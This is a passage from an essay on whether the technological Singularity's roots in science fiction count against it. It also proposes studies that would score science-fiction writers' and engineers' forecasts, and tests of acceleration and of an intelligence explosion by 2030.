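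Yudkowsky has said that he came to the idea as a teenager, when he read the note to "Bookworm, Run!" in Vinge's 1987 story collection and decided at once that Vinge was right. The note is non-fiction, but he probably would not have found it if Vinge had not been a novelist. Yudkowsky then influenced people who built the technology. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had got many of them interested in human-level AI, had helped DeepMind get funded and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

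Others started with Good's argument. The blog post *anticipating the singularity* (2008) opens with it and credits Vinge with the name. Chalmers also built his analysis on Good's reasoning and regretted that academics had paid it so little attention.

The idea reached practitioners by several routes, and fiction mattered mostly because it gave Vinge an audience for his essays. Most researchers probably never adopted the idea. Vinge said in 2010 that hundreds of thousands of them were working towards the Singularity, many without knowing it.

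People who already believed AI could speed up its own development founded some of the leading companies before anyone had measured whether it did, so those companies' existence is not independent evidence that the idea is right. The later measurements are better evidence, because they could have shown no acceleration.

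## Whether an origin in fiction counts against an idea

People who dismiss the Singularity as science fiction seldom set out their reasons. Written out, the argument is probably this:

1. The Singularity comes from science fiction.
2. Science-fiction writers choose ideas for drama, not truth.
3. So the Singularity deserves little belief.

The argument has respectable supporters. According to a *Rolling Stone* article quoted in Balloon Juice's *Late Night Open Thread* (2025), Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in astrophysics, moved to Silicon Valley and found ideas there that came more from science fiction than from science. The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) advised readers of frightening articles about AI to ask first whether the author knew anything about the technology. If not, he said, the author might be no better at predicting the future than Wells or Verne,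 "who were often wrong, though sometimes right".

### Where people get the idea

The claim that the Singularity originated in fiction is only partly true. A novelist did much to popularize the idea, but von Neumann and Good explained in technical terms how machines might produce better machines. Ideas also passed from laboratories to novels. In *The Consciousness Conundrum*, Horgan (2008) wrote that the early forecasts of Minsky and Simon inspired Clarke and other science-fiction writers, as well as Kurzweil, Moravec and Vinge. He meant this as a criticism, since the forecasts had failed. But if he is right, the idea of the Singularity comes at least as much from engineers' mistaken forecasts as from novelists' imaginations.

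In *Vico's Singularity*, published in Programmable Mutter, the political scientist Henry Farrell traces both sides of Silicon Valley's main dispute about AI to Vinge's 1993 essay. Vinge was a novelist, but the essay is nonfiction, and readers could check its claims about computer hardware.

How an idea reaches a person may matter more than where it began. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) describes a visit to the robotics institute at Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec had worked. Quite a few of the graduate students there knew of ideas like Moravec's through science fiction. Other people get them from non-fiction. In Geraci's survey of robotics enthusiasts, 30 per cent had read at least one book by Moravec, Kurzweil or a similar author.

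People who know the Singularity only from novels know a version that writers have selected and altered. The novelist Charles Stross, quoted in Canavan (2008), complained that many writers had misunderstood Vinge's idea and used it as "magic pixie dust that could do anything". Good's work, by contrast, gives readers an argument they can check.

### What choosing for drama does to an idea

Stross agrees that writers do not choose ideas for their truth. In a 2023 opinion article for Scientific American, he wrote that science-fiction authors are entertainers earning a living and that "any foresight is strictly coincidental". He also said that they recycle one another's material, much like a language model trained on the output of earlier models. If so, even a large number of novels about machines taking over should not be counted as independent opinions.

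An idea chosen for its drama can still be true. Wars, epidemics and murders are real, and novelists write about them because they are dramatic.

The most careful warning against using fiction as evidence came from inside the Singularity movement. According to LessWrong's *Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky coined that phrase in a 2003 talk. He explained it in his 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. He said that more than half the time, people responded to the subject of advanced AI by mentioning the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots.

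Yudkowsky's main objection was that a novelist has to choose a single course of events, whereas a forecaster can say "I don't know" or divide the probability among several outcomes. He illustrated this with a parody in which the hero enters an alien spacecraft carrying a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability, a crowbar with 20 per cent and a black discus with 45 per cent.

He also thought that stories lead people to consider the wrong possibilities. He measured evidence in bits, each of which doubles the odds. He treated the future shown in *The Matrix* as a 100-bit proposition, so before any evidence the odds in its favour are one to 2¹⁰⁰, or roughly one to a million trillion trillion. After 98 bits of evidence the odds are one to four, a probability of 20 per cent, and five more bits raise it to 89 per cent. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed just to make the possibility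 worth discussing, and someone who begins by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* does so without that evidence.

People can also treat a film as a precedent without believing it. Some object that AI led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, and Yudkowsky compared them to someone citing the fall of an Italian city in the fourteenth century. He had made a similar mistake himself when somebody used a character in Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* as evidence about links between brains and computers. He protested that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was arguing about a fictional character's abilities.

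Writers' taste for drama also affects what they leave out. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Yudkowsky quotes, asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly went extinct without warning. He thought this might be much more probable than a war that human heroes win, but it would be no fun to watch. The historian Jill Lepore, in Scientific American's *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction*, is interested in how the robots got so much power and who gave it to them, which films also skip. So there is good reason to doubt the battle scenes, but the real danger might be something no film has shown. Good did not predict a war, so refuting *The Terminator* does not refute him.

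### The comparison with religion

Horgan thought the Singularity had a different origin, calling it "a religious rather than a scientific vision" in a passage quoted by IEET's *Is The Singularity A Religious Doctrine*. He wanted scientists and engineers to work on problems such as poverty and climate change instead of indulging in fantasies of escape.

His better evidence came from neuroscientists. Eric Kandel told him that no one had "the foggiest notion" how a brain makes a conscious mind. Gerald Edelman said that a brain given exactly the same stimulus twice never produces the same set of signals. Like his point about the brain's code, these objections apply mainly to copying a person's mind into a computer, which is also the part of the Singularity most like a religious promise.

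Geraci, a scholar of religion, compares in detail the ideas of Moravec, Kurzweil and similar authors with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. He finds close parallels and calls the modern ideas "Apocalyptic AI".

| Ancient apocalyptic writings | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|
| Evil forces make good people suffer | Bodies limit what people can learn, and then they die |
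| God will soon defeat evil, as he has planned | Evolution will soon and inevitably produce superhuman machines |
| A new kingdom replaces this world | Minds live in a virtual world |
| The faithful receive glorified bodies | People copy their minds into machines |
| The dead rise | Computers recreate the dead |

Kurzweil has described this work as a spiritual quest and written of the need for a new religion, so Geraci has a basis for connecting it with religion. Geraci says the promises deserve study whether or not they are plausible. His research helps explain why people find them attractive, but he does not offer it as evidence that they are false.

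Geraci also describes how Japanese factories once brought in Shinto priests to perform rituals for newly installed robots. Religion may have helped the workers welcome the robots, but it presumably had no effect on how well the robots worked.

The best-known form of the comparison is MacLeod's joke about "the Rapture for nerds". Horgan, Stross and the novelist Cory Doctorow all quoted it as MacLeod's own opinion, but a character says it in his novel *The Cassini Division*, where the nerds turn out to be right. Anyone who uses the line as evidence against the Singularity is therefore relying on a work of fiction whose plot supports the opposite view.

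Doctorow (2007) built a theory on the joke in *The Progressive Apocalypse and Other Futurismic Delights*. He argued that people who think the world is getting worse expect it to end in an apocalypse, and that people who believe in progress have imagined a happy equivalent. But he described Vinge's Singularity as the moment when people can copy their minds into software, while Vinge's definition requires only the creation of greater-than-human intelligence.

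Damien Broderick, an Australian writer who had published a book about the Singularity in 1997, replied to Doctorow's column that the idea was "a metaphor drawn from science". He pointed out that in 1986 Vinge had already called the overlap with religious excitement about the coming millennium "an ironic accident of the calendar". Such denials prove little, since believers of any kind would say their own belief was different. Broderick also admitted that everything beyond the rising curve of technology was guesswork, mixed with hope and dread.

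Stross was blunter in *Dude, you broke the future* (2018), where he wrote that "if it looks like a religion it's probably a religion". That rule is too loose, because nuclear war is a real danger even though it looks a good deal like the end of the world in the Book of Revelation.

The comparison with religion is most useful for identifying claims that people may believe because they want them to be true, such as eternal life, reunion with the dead, and dates that fall just within the forecaster's lifetime. It is less useful against Good's intelligence explosion, which involves no promise of salvation and might kill everyone. Doom is also part of the apocalyptic tradition, but if both paradise and extinction count as religious, almost any forecast of enormous change will fit the comparison, whether or not it is true.

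### Nordmann's better objection

In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann made a stronger case against the Singularity that does not depend on its origin in fiction. He began by doubting that technological progress had accelerated at all. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and computers. Child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 per cent over those years. Nordmann, born in 1956, thought he had seen much less change.

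A reader replied with a long list of inventions that had changed people's lives since about 1957. Neither list settles the question, because each compiler chose what to include. Nordmann's figure for child mortality is better evidence because it measures how technology benefited people, though only in one way.

Nordmann then attacked the extending of trends. In 2002 people could send a computer 2 bits a minute through a brain interface, and by 2006 they could send 40, or about five letters. Enthusiasts concluded that by 2020 such communication would be as fast as speech. Nordmann objected that they had ignored the great concentration needed to send each bit. In 2023, brain implants enabled two paralysed people to communicate at 62 and 78 words a minute, about half the speed of ordinary conversation. The forecast was too early, as Nordmann expected, but the concentration required was a less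 serious obstacle than he thought.

Nordmann's objections do not depend on the Singularity's origin in fiction. They count most against Kurzweil, because he relied on trends, and hardly affect Good's argument, which did not use them.

### When an idea's origin is evidence

The *genetic fallacy* is the mistake of judging a claim by its origin instead of by the reasons for it. The chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of benzene's ring of carbon atoms when he dozed by the fire and dreamed of a snake seizing its own tail. Chemists believe in the ring because it explains how benzene behaves, regardless of how Kekulé thought of it.

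Readers can likewise check Good's deduction about ultraintelligent machines without caring whether he got it from a story. Asking whether he read science fiction also wouldn't reveal a doubtful claim elsewhere in his paper, that designing such a machine would require a better understanding of the human brain, human thought or both. Language model developers have come a long way without much of either.

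Defenders of science fiction often list fictional ideas that engineers later built. A speaker in Nautilus says everyone cites the flip phone, whose designers took inspiration from the props in *Star Trek*. Wells's atomic bombs are a more serious example. These cases show that fictional ideas can come true, but not how often they do.

An idea's origin is fair evidence when people have little else to go on, because it reflects how the idea was selected. Suppose there are 1,000 ideas about future technology, and 200 of them are true. With no other information, an idea has a 20 per cent chance of being true. Now suppose fiction writers use 10 per cent of the true ideas and 20 per cent of the false ones. Fiction then contains 20 true ideas and 160 false ones, so an idea from fiction has a 20/180, or about 11 per cent, chance of being true. Whether an origin in fiction raises or lowers the chance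 depends on which of the two shares is larger.

| True ideas taken up by fiction | False ideas taken up by fiction | Chance that an idea from fiction is true |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 11% |
| 10% | 10% | 20% |
| 20% | 10% | 33% |

Nobody has measured these shares, and counting science fiction's failures is not enough to find them. In the second row, fiction has four false ideas for every true one, but a fictional origin does not count against an idea, because ideas from other sources are just as likely to be false. A critic would have to show that similar ideas from other sources come true more often. The scored records of writers and engineers cannot be used to show this, because the two groups' predictions cover different subjects, horizons and levels of difficulty.

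The third row might apply if engineers build what they read about. Stross thinks this is already happening, and complains that billionaires are trying to make the stories of their youth come true. He says Mark Zuckerberg, for example, had spent $10 billion trying to create the virtual world of Neal Stephenson's novel *Snow Crash*. Money makes an attempt more likely, but it doesn't guarantee that the technology will work or that anyone will want it. Non-fiction can also lead readers to imitate what it describes. Noahpinion's *In defense of science fiction* points out that Michael Lewis wrote *Liar's Poker* as a warning about bond traders, but readers asked him how to become one.

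The better people can test an idea, the less its origin matters. Suppose a test passes every true idea and only one false idea in 100. An idea with a 20 per cent chance of being true rises to 96 per cent if it passes, and one with an 11 per cent chance rises to 93 per cent. The gap between them shrinks from nine percentage points to less than four. If the test passes only one false idea in 1,000, both end above 99 per cent.

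No test of the Singularity is that good yet. Good's main step is logically sound, but nobody knows whether each improvement in AI will lead to another of similar size, and nobody can test the prediction barrier in advance. An origin in fiction can still reasonably lower belief in those parts, and it should count most against details that come only from stories.

The calculation is also easy to misuse. A person who had already allowed for the influence of novels in arriving at 20 per cent would count the same evidence twice by cutting the figure to 11. If a film is the only reason someone is considering an idea, Yudkowsky's argument about bits suggests that 20 per cent was far too high a starting point.

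### The same test for engineers

Engineers' claims are also filtered before the public hears them. Nordmann described large projects that combine several fields, where the specialists cannot check one another's work and all want the project to succeed, so "modest researchers recruit one another into immodest funding schemes". A team that promises less may never get the money, in which case the public never hears its more accurate forecast.

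Geraci recounts that when the US Congress was considering a nanotechnology research programme, it invited Kurzweil to speak in favour. Kurzweil told the legislators that human beings are the species that seeks to extend its horizons. Geraci says that advocacy by Kurzweil and others led Congress to double its spending on the field. This may overstate their influence, but the legislators certainly heard from an advocate of the research. Doctorow similarly complains that consultants, investors and entrepreneurs tend to predict a future with more of whatever they are selling.

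Pride can have the same effect as money, and it affects sceptics too. Horgan had written a book about how the mind resists explanation before he judged the Singularity, so he had a position to defend. But he admitted that at 54 he would love to believe in it, so his conclusion went against his wishes.

The same arithmetic applies to a company's promises as to fiction. Suppose an investor thinks a new AI system has a 20 per cent chance of doing what its maker promises. If the head of the company would make the promise 95 per cent of the time when it was true and 90 per cent of the time when it was false, hearing it should raise the investor's estimate only to 21 per cent. The head of the company may know more about the system than anyone else, but the investor learns almost none of that from the promise.

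A statement against the speaker's interest can be much more informative. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a system is dangerous, and that its engineers would warn of danger 50 per cent of the time if the system was dangerous and 5 per cent of the time if it was safe. Their warning should raise the estimate to 71 per cent. But a warning can also serve their employer, by making the product sound powerful or encouraging rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. If those motives raise the rate of false warnings to 25 per cent, the same warning should raise the estimate only to 33 per cent.

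This is why it is hard to learn much from the opinions of Huang and Amodei alone. Huang sells the chips that AI companies need, so he had reason to call predictions of extinction science fiction whether or not they were sound. Amodei's warnings could put customers off, but they could also make his company look powerful and responsible. These interests don't make either man wrong, and to say they do would be another case of the genetic fallacy.

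Wilks was right that hands-on experience matters, but the people who have it usually also have a stake in the technology. Their advantage over novelists is greatest when they publish measurements that others can check. When a company withholds its evidence, as Anthropic did with much of what METR found most informative, outsiders have to give more weight to who is speaking and what they stand to gain.

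## What evidence would settle the comparison

No published study appears to have scored science-fiction writers and practitioners on similar forecasts under the same rules. Researchers could score old forecasts, whose outcomes they can look up, and have an answer within months. Using new forecasts would take years but would rule out hindsight.

### Scoring old forecasts

The sample should come from a list that someone could have drawn up before the outcomes were known. Researchers could take every issue of several general magazines and engineering journals from 1950 to 1995, together with the non-fiction of everyone who had published a science-fiction novel by then. They would pick pages at random and keep every dated technology forecast on them, leaving out undated ones so that scorers would not have to invent deadlines.

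Time capsules provide a few ready-made lists of forecasts. For a 1987 capsule, 24 science-fiction writers answered the question "What will life be like in the year 2012?", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Worldwide Economic Collapse*. Salon (2012) adds that some famous scientists also wrote letters for it, so the capsule contains 25-year forecasts from both groups. Comparing them would make a good pilot study, but the sample is too small to settle anything, and some of the scientists may not count as practitioners. A second capsule, which Writers of the Future opened in 2023 after 25 years, held answers about education from 31 writers and illustrators.

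A larger sample of engineers comes from early 2006, when more than 700 Fellows of the IEEE, the society that publishes *IEEE Spectrum*, answered an online survey. Newswise's *Bursting tech bubbles before they balloon* reports that they expected abundant computing power and very fast fibre networks within 20 years, but no significant commercial impact from quantum computing or nanotechnology. Those 20 years are now up, but the answers would still need careful scoring. According to URENIO's *Tech experts forecast the next wave of innovation* (2006), 78 per cent of respondents doubted that a commercial quantum computer would reach the market within 50 years. Companies have sold quantum computers since 2011, so most of the Fellows were literally wrong about the market, though they were arguably right to expect no significant commercial impact within 20 years.

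The researchers would then match forecasts by field, year and horizon. They might pair a novelist's 1965 forecast about computers in 1985 with an engineer's 1967 forecast about computers in 1988. They would exclude unmatched forecasts, so the result would apply only to subjects that both groups discussed. They should publish a list of the excluded forecasts to show what only one group had thought about.

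An editor would rewrite every forecast in plain language so that scorers could not recognise Clarke's prose. Two scorers would separately judge each forecast and then guess whether it came from a science-fiction writer or an engineer. If they guessed right much more than half the time, the rewriting would have failed to hide the source.

Other people should rate how difficult each forecast was, using only newspapers, textbooks and encyclopaedias from before it was made. They would still know, for example, that astronauts reached the Moon, and would find it hard to set that knowledge aside. A language model trained only on texts from before the forecast would lack this hindsight. In principle it could estimate how likely the forecast looked at the time, though someone would have to check the accuracy of its estimates.

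Omissions need a separate score. The Kurzweil Library's *1987 time-capsule predictions for 2012* (2012) notes that the capsule's predictions omitted AI applications, the Web and ubiquitous smartphones. Historians who had not seen the forecasts could list the 30 most important new technologies of each period, and scorers could count how many each group had mentioned. The count should be adjusted for length, since a book about the future has room to mention more technologies than a letter.

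Finally, researchers should compare both groups' forecasts with a simple extrapolation. In 1987 the world had about five billion people and was adding roughly 90 million a year. Adding the same number each year would have given about 7.3 billion in 2012, close to the actual 7.1 billion and much better than Asimov's forecast of eight to ten billion. But a constant growth rate of about 1.8 per cent a year would have given 7.8 billion. Researchers should therefore choose the extrapolation rule before they see any results, so that they can't pick whichever one makes their preferred group look better.

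### How many forecasts the study needs

Suppose that one group is right 50 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent. The number of independent forecasts needed from each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two hit rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of reporting a difference that does not exist to 5 per cent. The 0.84 gives the study an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, which statisticians call its *power*. With rates of 0.5 and 0.4, *n* is 7.84 × 0.49 ÷ 0.01, or about 385. A gap of 20 percentage points (50 against 30) would take only 91 forecasts per group, while a gap of five (50 against 45) would take about 1,560.

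Arb's scores for forecasts at least 30 years ahead include 52 clear outcomes for Asimov, 60 for Heinlein and 277 for Clarke. A study of two groups with samples the size of Asimov's and Heinlein's would detect a ten-point difference less than one time in five, so a finding of "no significant difference" would be almost no evidence that the groups were equally accurate.

The three writers have 389 clear outcomes between them, which would be enough for one group if the forecasts were independent, as the formula assumes. Forecasts that always succeed or fail together provide only as much evidence as a single forecast. Someone who expects cheap rockets, for example, will probably also predict Moon bases, orbital hotels and holidays on Mars, and if rockets stay expensive, all three predictions fail for the same reason.

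To allow for this, statisticians multiply the required sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of forecasts per author and *r* measures how alike one author's results are, from 0 (no more alike than those of different authors) to 1 (always the same). Nobody knows *r* for technology forecasts. If *r* is only 0.05, the requirements are as follows.

| Forecasts per author | Forecasts needed per group | Authors needed per group |
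|---|---|---|
| 1 | 385 | 385 |
| 5 | 462 | 93 |
| 20 | 751 | 38 |
| 130 | about 2,870 | 23 |

On the same assumption, Clarke's 277 forecasts count as about 19 independent ones when used as evidence about science-fiction writers in general, and all three writers' forecasts together count as fewer than 50. The study needs more authors. Adding more of Clarke's forecasts would hardly help, because one author's forecasts can't count as more than 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 independent ones.

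A sensible target would be about 93 authors per group, with five clear forecasts each. In Arb's data, 15 per cent of the outcomes were unclear, so researchers would need to collect about 545 forecasts per group to get 462 clear ones. According to Spicer, Arb spent five person-weeks on data collection alone. Tracking down nearly two hundred mostly forgotten authors would take far longer, even if software did much of the scoring.

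Forecasts by different authors can also fail together, as predictions of Moon bases did when governments stopped paying for Moon landings. Matching writers' forecasts with engineers' helps, because an event that surprises both groups lowers both hit rates and much of the difference between them remains.

### Double careers and copied inventions

After classifying each forecast by its maker's role at the time, researchers should repeat the analysis without people such as Clarke and Vinge, who both wrote fiction and did technical work. If the result changes, it depends on those few people. Recording technical training separately from profession would also help. If novelists with engineering degrees did as well as engineers, and other novelists did worse, the engineers' advantage would come from their training rather than from building the technology.

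Influence is harder to deal with. Jordan proposed combining automated searches of computing papers with close reading to judge how much influence each reference to science fiction reflected. Researchers could use the same approach to find devices that engineers had copied from stories or essays. The study should report results with and without the forecasts that somebody is known to have tried to carry out. Both successful and failed attempts should count, since removing only the successes would leave the failures in. The rule should also cover engineers who forecast a product and then built it.

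The possible results would have different practical consequences.

| Result | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Practitioners do better at every horizon | Give their long-range forecasts extra weight too |
| Practitioners do better only up to ten years ahead | Trust them on coming products, but give their profession little weight beyond that |
| Writers mention more of the important technologies but have a lower hit rate | Ask writers what might happen and someone else how likely it is |
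| The groups differ by less than five points in a study large enough to show it | Choose forecasters by their records |
| Neither group beats the trend | Use the trend |

### Putting the same questions to both groups

RAND came close to running the forward-looking version of this study in 1964. Gordon and Helmer gave their science panel a list of 49 possible breakthroughs. Before seeing anyone else's dates, each member was asked to divide 100 per cent among several periods according to when each breakthrough might happen. If the individual answers survive in an archive, someone could calculate Brier scores for them. Spicer considers Brier scores inappropriate for the kind of predictions Arb collected, but the RAND panel's predictions included probabilities. Very few of the respondents were writers, however, so the scores would be better evidence about Asimov and Clarke than about science-fiction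 writers in general.

A new study could recruit at least a hundred science-fiction writers and a hundred engineers and pay them for accuracy. Writers could propose half the questions and engineers the other half, so that the choice of questions favored neither group. Each question would need a date, a threshold and a named source for the answer, to keep participants from interpreting it differently. One of RAND's respondents complained that people who agreed about every aspect of technology could still give answers at opposite ends of the range for that reason.

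The study should also ask for probabilities, which the survey of IEEE Fellows did not. Foresight Institute's *IEEE Fellows make nanotechnology timing predictions* reports that 51.9 per cent of them thought it likely that "smart dust", networks of tiny wireless sensors, would be widely deployed. That share is not the probability the group gave it, because if every Fellow had put the chance at 60 per cent, all of them could have answered "likely".

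The number of questions matters more than the number of people, because a thousand forecasters answering ten questions are still tested on only ten outcomes. If the gap between the two groups' Brier scores has a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions, detecting an average gap of 0.03 would take 196 independent questions (7.84 × 0.15² ÷ 0.03²). The 2022 tournament with superforecasters and specialists had 172. Since a single surprise would affect the outcomes of many questions about AI, the new study would need either more than 196 questions or a wide range of subjects.

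Results for 2030 would not show who is better at forecasting 2050. In RAND's study, the middle half of the answers typically spanned about as many years as the panel was looking ahead, so for something expected in 2000 they ran from roughly 1988 to 2024. The new study should therefore include questions about 2035 and 2050 from the start, and someone should commit to scoring them. It should also record whether each miss was too early or too late. Roy Amara, a former head of the Institute for the Future, thought that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. The results would show whether that is true of both groups.

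### Writers as paid advisers

A guide can be useful without being accurate. Tran reports that the design researcher Don Norman credited science fiction with three contributions to the design of computers: prediction, social sensitivity and the generation of scenarios. Gordon points out that asking what will happen, whether it is desirable and how to bring it about may each require a different kind of expert.

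The best-known official use of novelists is the Red Team, which the French defence ministry launched in 2019. Scientists and officers advise its authors, scriptwriters and illustrators, who number about ten according to a record of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament. Denis-Rémis and Colas (2022), who come from the university and the defence agency involved, explain that the ministry must plan around long engineering cycles even though forecasting errors are numerous. A warship ordered today may still be in service in the 2060s, so the ministry has reason to consider what might threaten it then.

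The writers had almost complete freedom to imagine the worst threats to France between 2030 and 2060. In three seasons they produced eight scenarios, including ones on neural implants, piracy, the creation of new states and a private rush into space. In one called Epiplastie, a bacterium destroys the world's plastic. Members of a successor programme, RADAR, have since used the scenario to study how such an attack would affect industry and people's health. People can also use it to find out how much military equipment depends on plastic, without believing that the bacterium will exist.

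The Ministère des Armées' *Bilan d'activités 2024* calls the Red Team's role valuable and credits it with spreading a spirit of innovation among strategic decision-makers, but it names no decision that changed as a result and doesn't measure the benefit. An outside researcher who studied the project was more critical, writing for PRIO, the Peace Research Institute Oslo, that there had been no critical debate about it at all, and worrying about its effect on civil-military relations and democracy. *The French army's Red Team program* asks whether a genre built on paradox suits an organisation that needs efficiency and pragmatism.

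Measuring the benefit would not be difficult. The ministry could randomly give 20 of 40 planning teams a novelist's scenario and the other 20 a briefing of the same length by defence analysts. Each team would list the threats it saw and the changes it recommended. Judges who did not know which material a team had read would rate the lists for novelty and plausibility, and years later someone would check which threats had appeared. The second group needs a briefing because almost any stimulus may be better than none. France's armed forces also draw too little on think tanks and academic research in their foresight work, according to Theatrum Belli's *Fonction anticipation stratégique et prospectives des armées*, which reproduces a report by the national audit office.

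In 2011 Brian David Johnson, then the futurist at the chipmaker Intel, published a method he called science-fiction prototyping. A designer starts with a real piece of research, imagines a world in which people use it, writes a story about how it affects them, and then considers what the story taught the designer about the technology. This makes sense for a company that must choose a chip's features years before anyone buys it, but a vivid story is not evidence that the chip improved. To find out whether the stories help, Intel would have to compare similar projects with and without them, for example by counting the design faults each team caught before launch.

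### Experiments on machines that do not exist

Frederik Pohl once wrote that a good science-fiction story should be able to predict the traffic jam and not just the automobile. In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) propose laboratory experiments to test such social effects, which novelists can only imagine. Researchers would simulate a future technology, assign volunteers at random to different versions of it, and measure how they behave.

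Their main example is their own research on driverless cars. Starting in 2016, they asked people whom such a car should save if it could not avoid a crash. As citizens, people wanted cars to save as many lives as possible, but as buyers they preferred cars that put passengers first. A later online experiment, the Moral Machine, collected over 40 million decisions from around the world. It varied several features of each accident at once to show which ones people would trade for others.

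The simulation can be as simple as a written description or as elaborate as a mock Mars base in the desert. Virtual reality, imitation apps and machines with a hidden human operator fall in between. In one experiment, volunteers took orders from a robot boss that blinked and moved its neck by itself, but experimenters watching through cameras made its decisions.

Rahwan and colleagues identify three ways that simulating a future technology with volunteers could mislead. Volunteers may not behave as real users would. The technology may turn out differently from the one people were asked about, as happened with early surveys on whether people would accept mind-enhancing nanotechnology. Society may also change, as it did when the Covid pandemic made people more willing to accept care robots. Better simulations help only with the first problem. For the other two, they advise studying technologies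 that already exist at least as small prototypes and whose effects will be quick and moderate.

That advice excludes the Singularity, which would change almost everything at once. The method could still test parts of it, such as how readily people obey a machine they believe is smarter than they are.

The proposal is weak because its case studies show only that the experiments were relevant to later debates, not that they predicted later behaviour. About a decade ago, experiments found that people cooperated less with well-meaning machines than with humans because they thought it acceptable to exploit a machine. Now that millions of people deal with AI agents, researchers could repeat those experiments with real agents to check whether the earlier results hold. If they do, experiments would deserve more trust than a novelist's or an engineer's guess about how people will react.

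### What to watch for by 2030

Each of the three meanings of the Singularity needs its own test, with the thresholds fixed in advance. The ones below are suggestions.

| Meaning | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Rates of improvement rise in several unrelated technologies, and world output grows by more than 6 per cent a year for three years | Computing speeds up, but energy, medicine and transport improve no faster than before |
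| Intelligence explosion | AI does most AI research, and each gain of a given size takes less time than the last | AI does most AI research, but equal gains take as long as before, or longer |
| Prediction barrier | Forecasts become much less accurate in fields where machines surpass people, but not in others | Forecasts are about equally accurate in both |

World output has grown by about 3 per cent a year in recent decades. Requiring three years of fast growth would rule out a rebound from a recession. Slower growth by 2030 would be only weak evidence against accelerating change, because new technologies often take decades to affect the economy.

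For the intelligence explosion, a useful measure is the amount of computing needed to train a model to a fixed standard. Suppose better methods halve this amount in eight months, then halve it again in six, and again in four and a half. Each halving takes three-quarters as long as the one before, so if the pattern continued, the whole series would take 8 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 32 months. In practice, it would hit some limit first. If every halving instead took eight months, there would be only six in four years. The two patterns would look very different by 2030. Because more chips for experiments could also speed up the halvings, the chip supply would have to stay roughly constant, or researchers would have to correct for its growth. A single increase in pace, like the one METR estimated at Anthropic, fits either pattern. If governments or companies deliberately slowed the research, steady halvings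 would not count against the intelligence explosion.

Forecasters can only partly test the prediction barrier before greater-than-human intelligence exists. They could give sealed probabilities now for developments by 2030 in mathematics, where AI is already very strong, and in plumbing or nursing, where it is not. If their accuracy fell sharply in mathematics alone, that would give the weak version of the claim some support, though a machine that is superhuman at mathematics is still much less than Vinge had in mind. To test the barrier directly, they could also seal a second set of answers that would count only if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2030.

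Even if Vinge's range of dates proves right, people will still have to find out whether the intelligence explosion and the barrier follow. Machines could also miss his dates and still set off an explosion in 2040.
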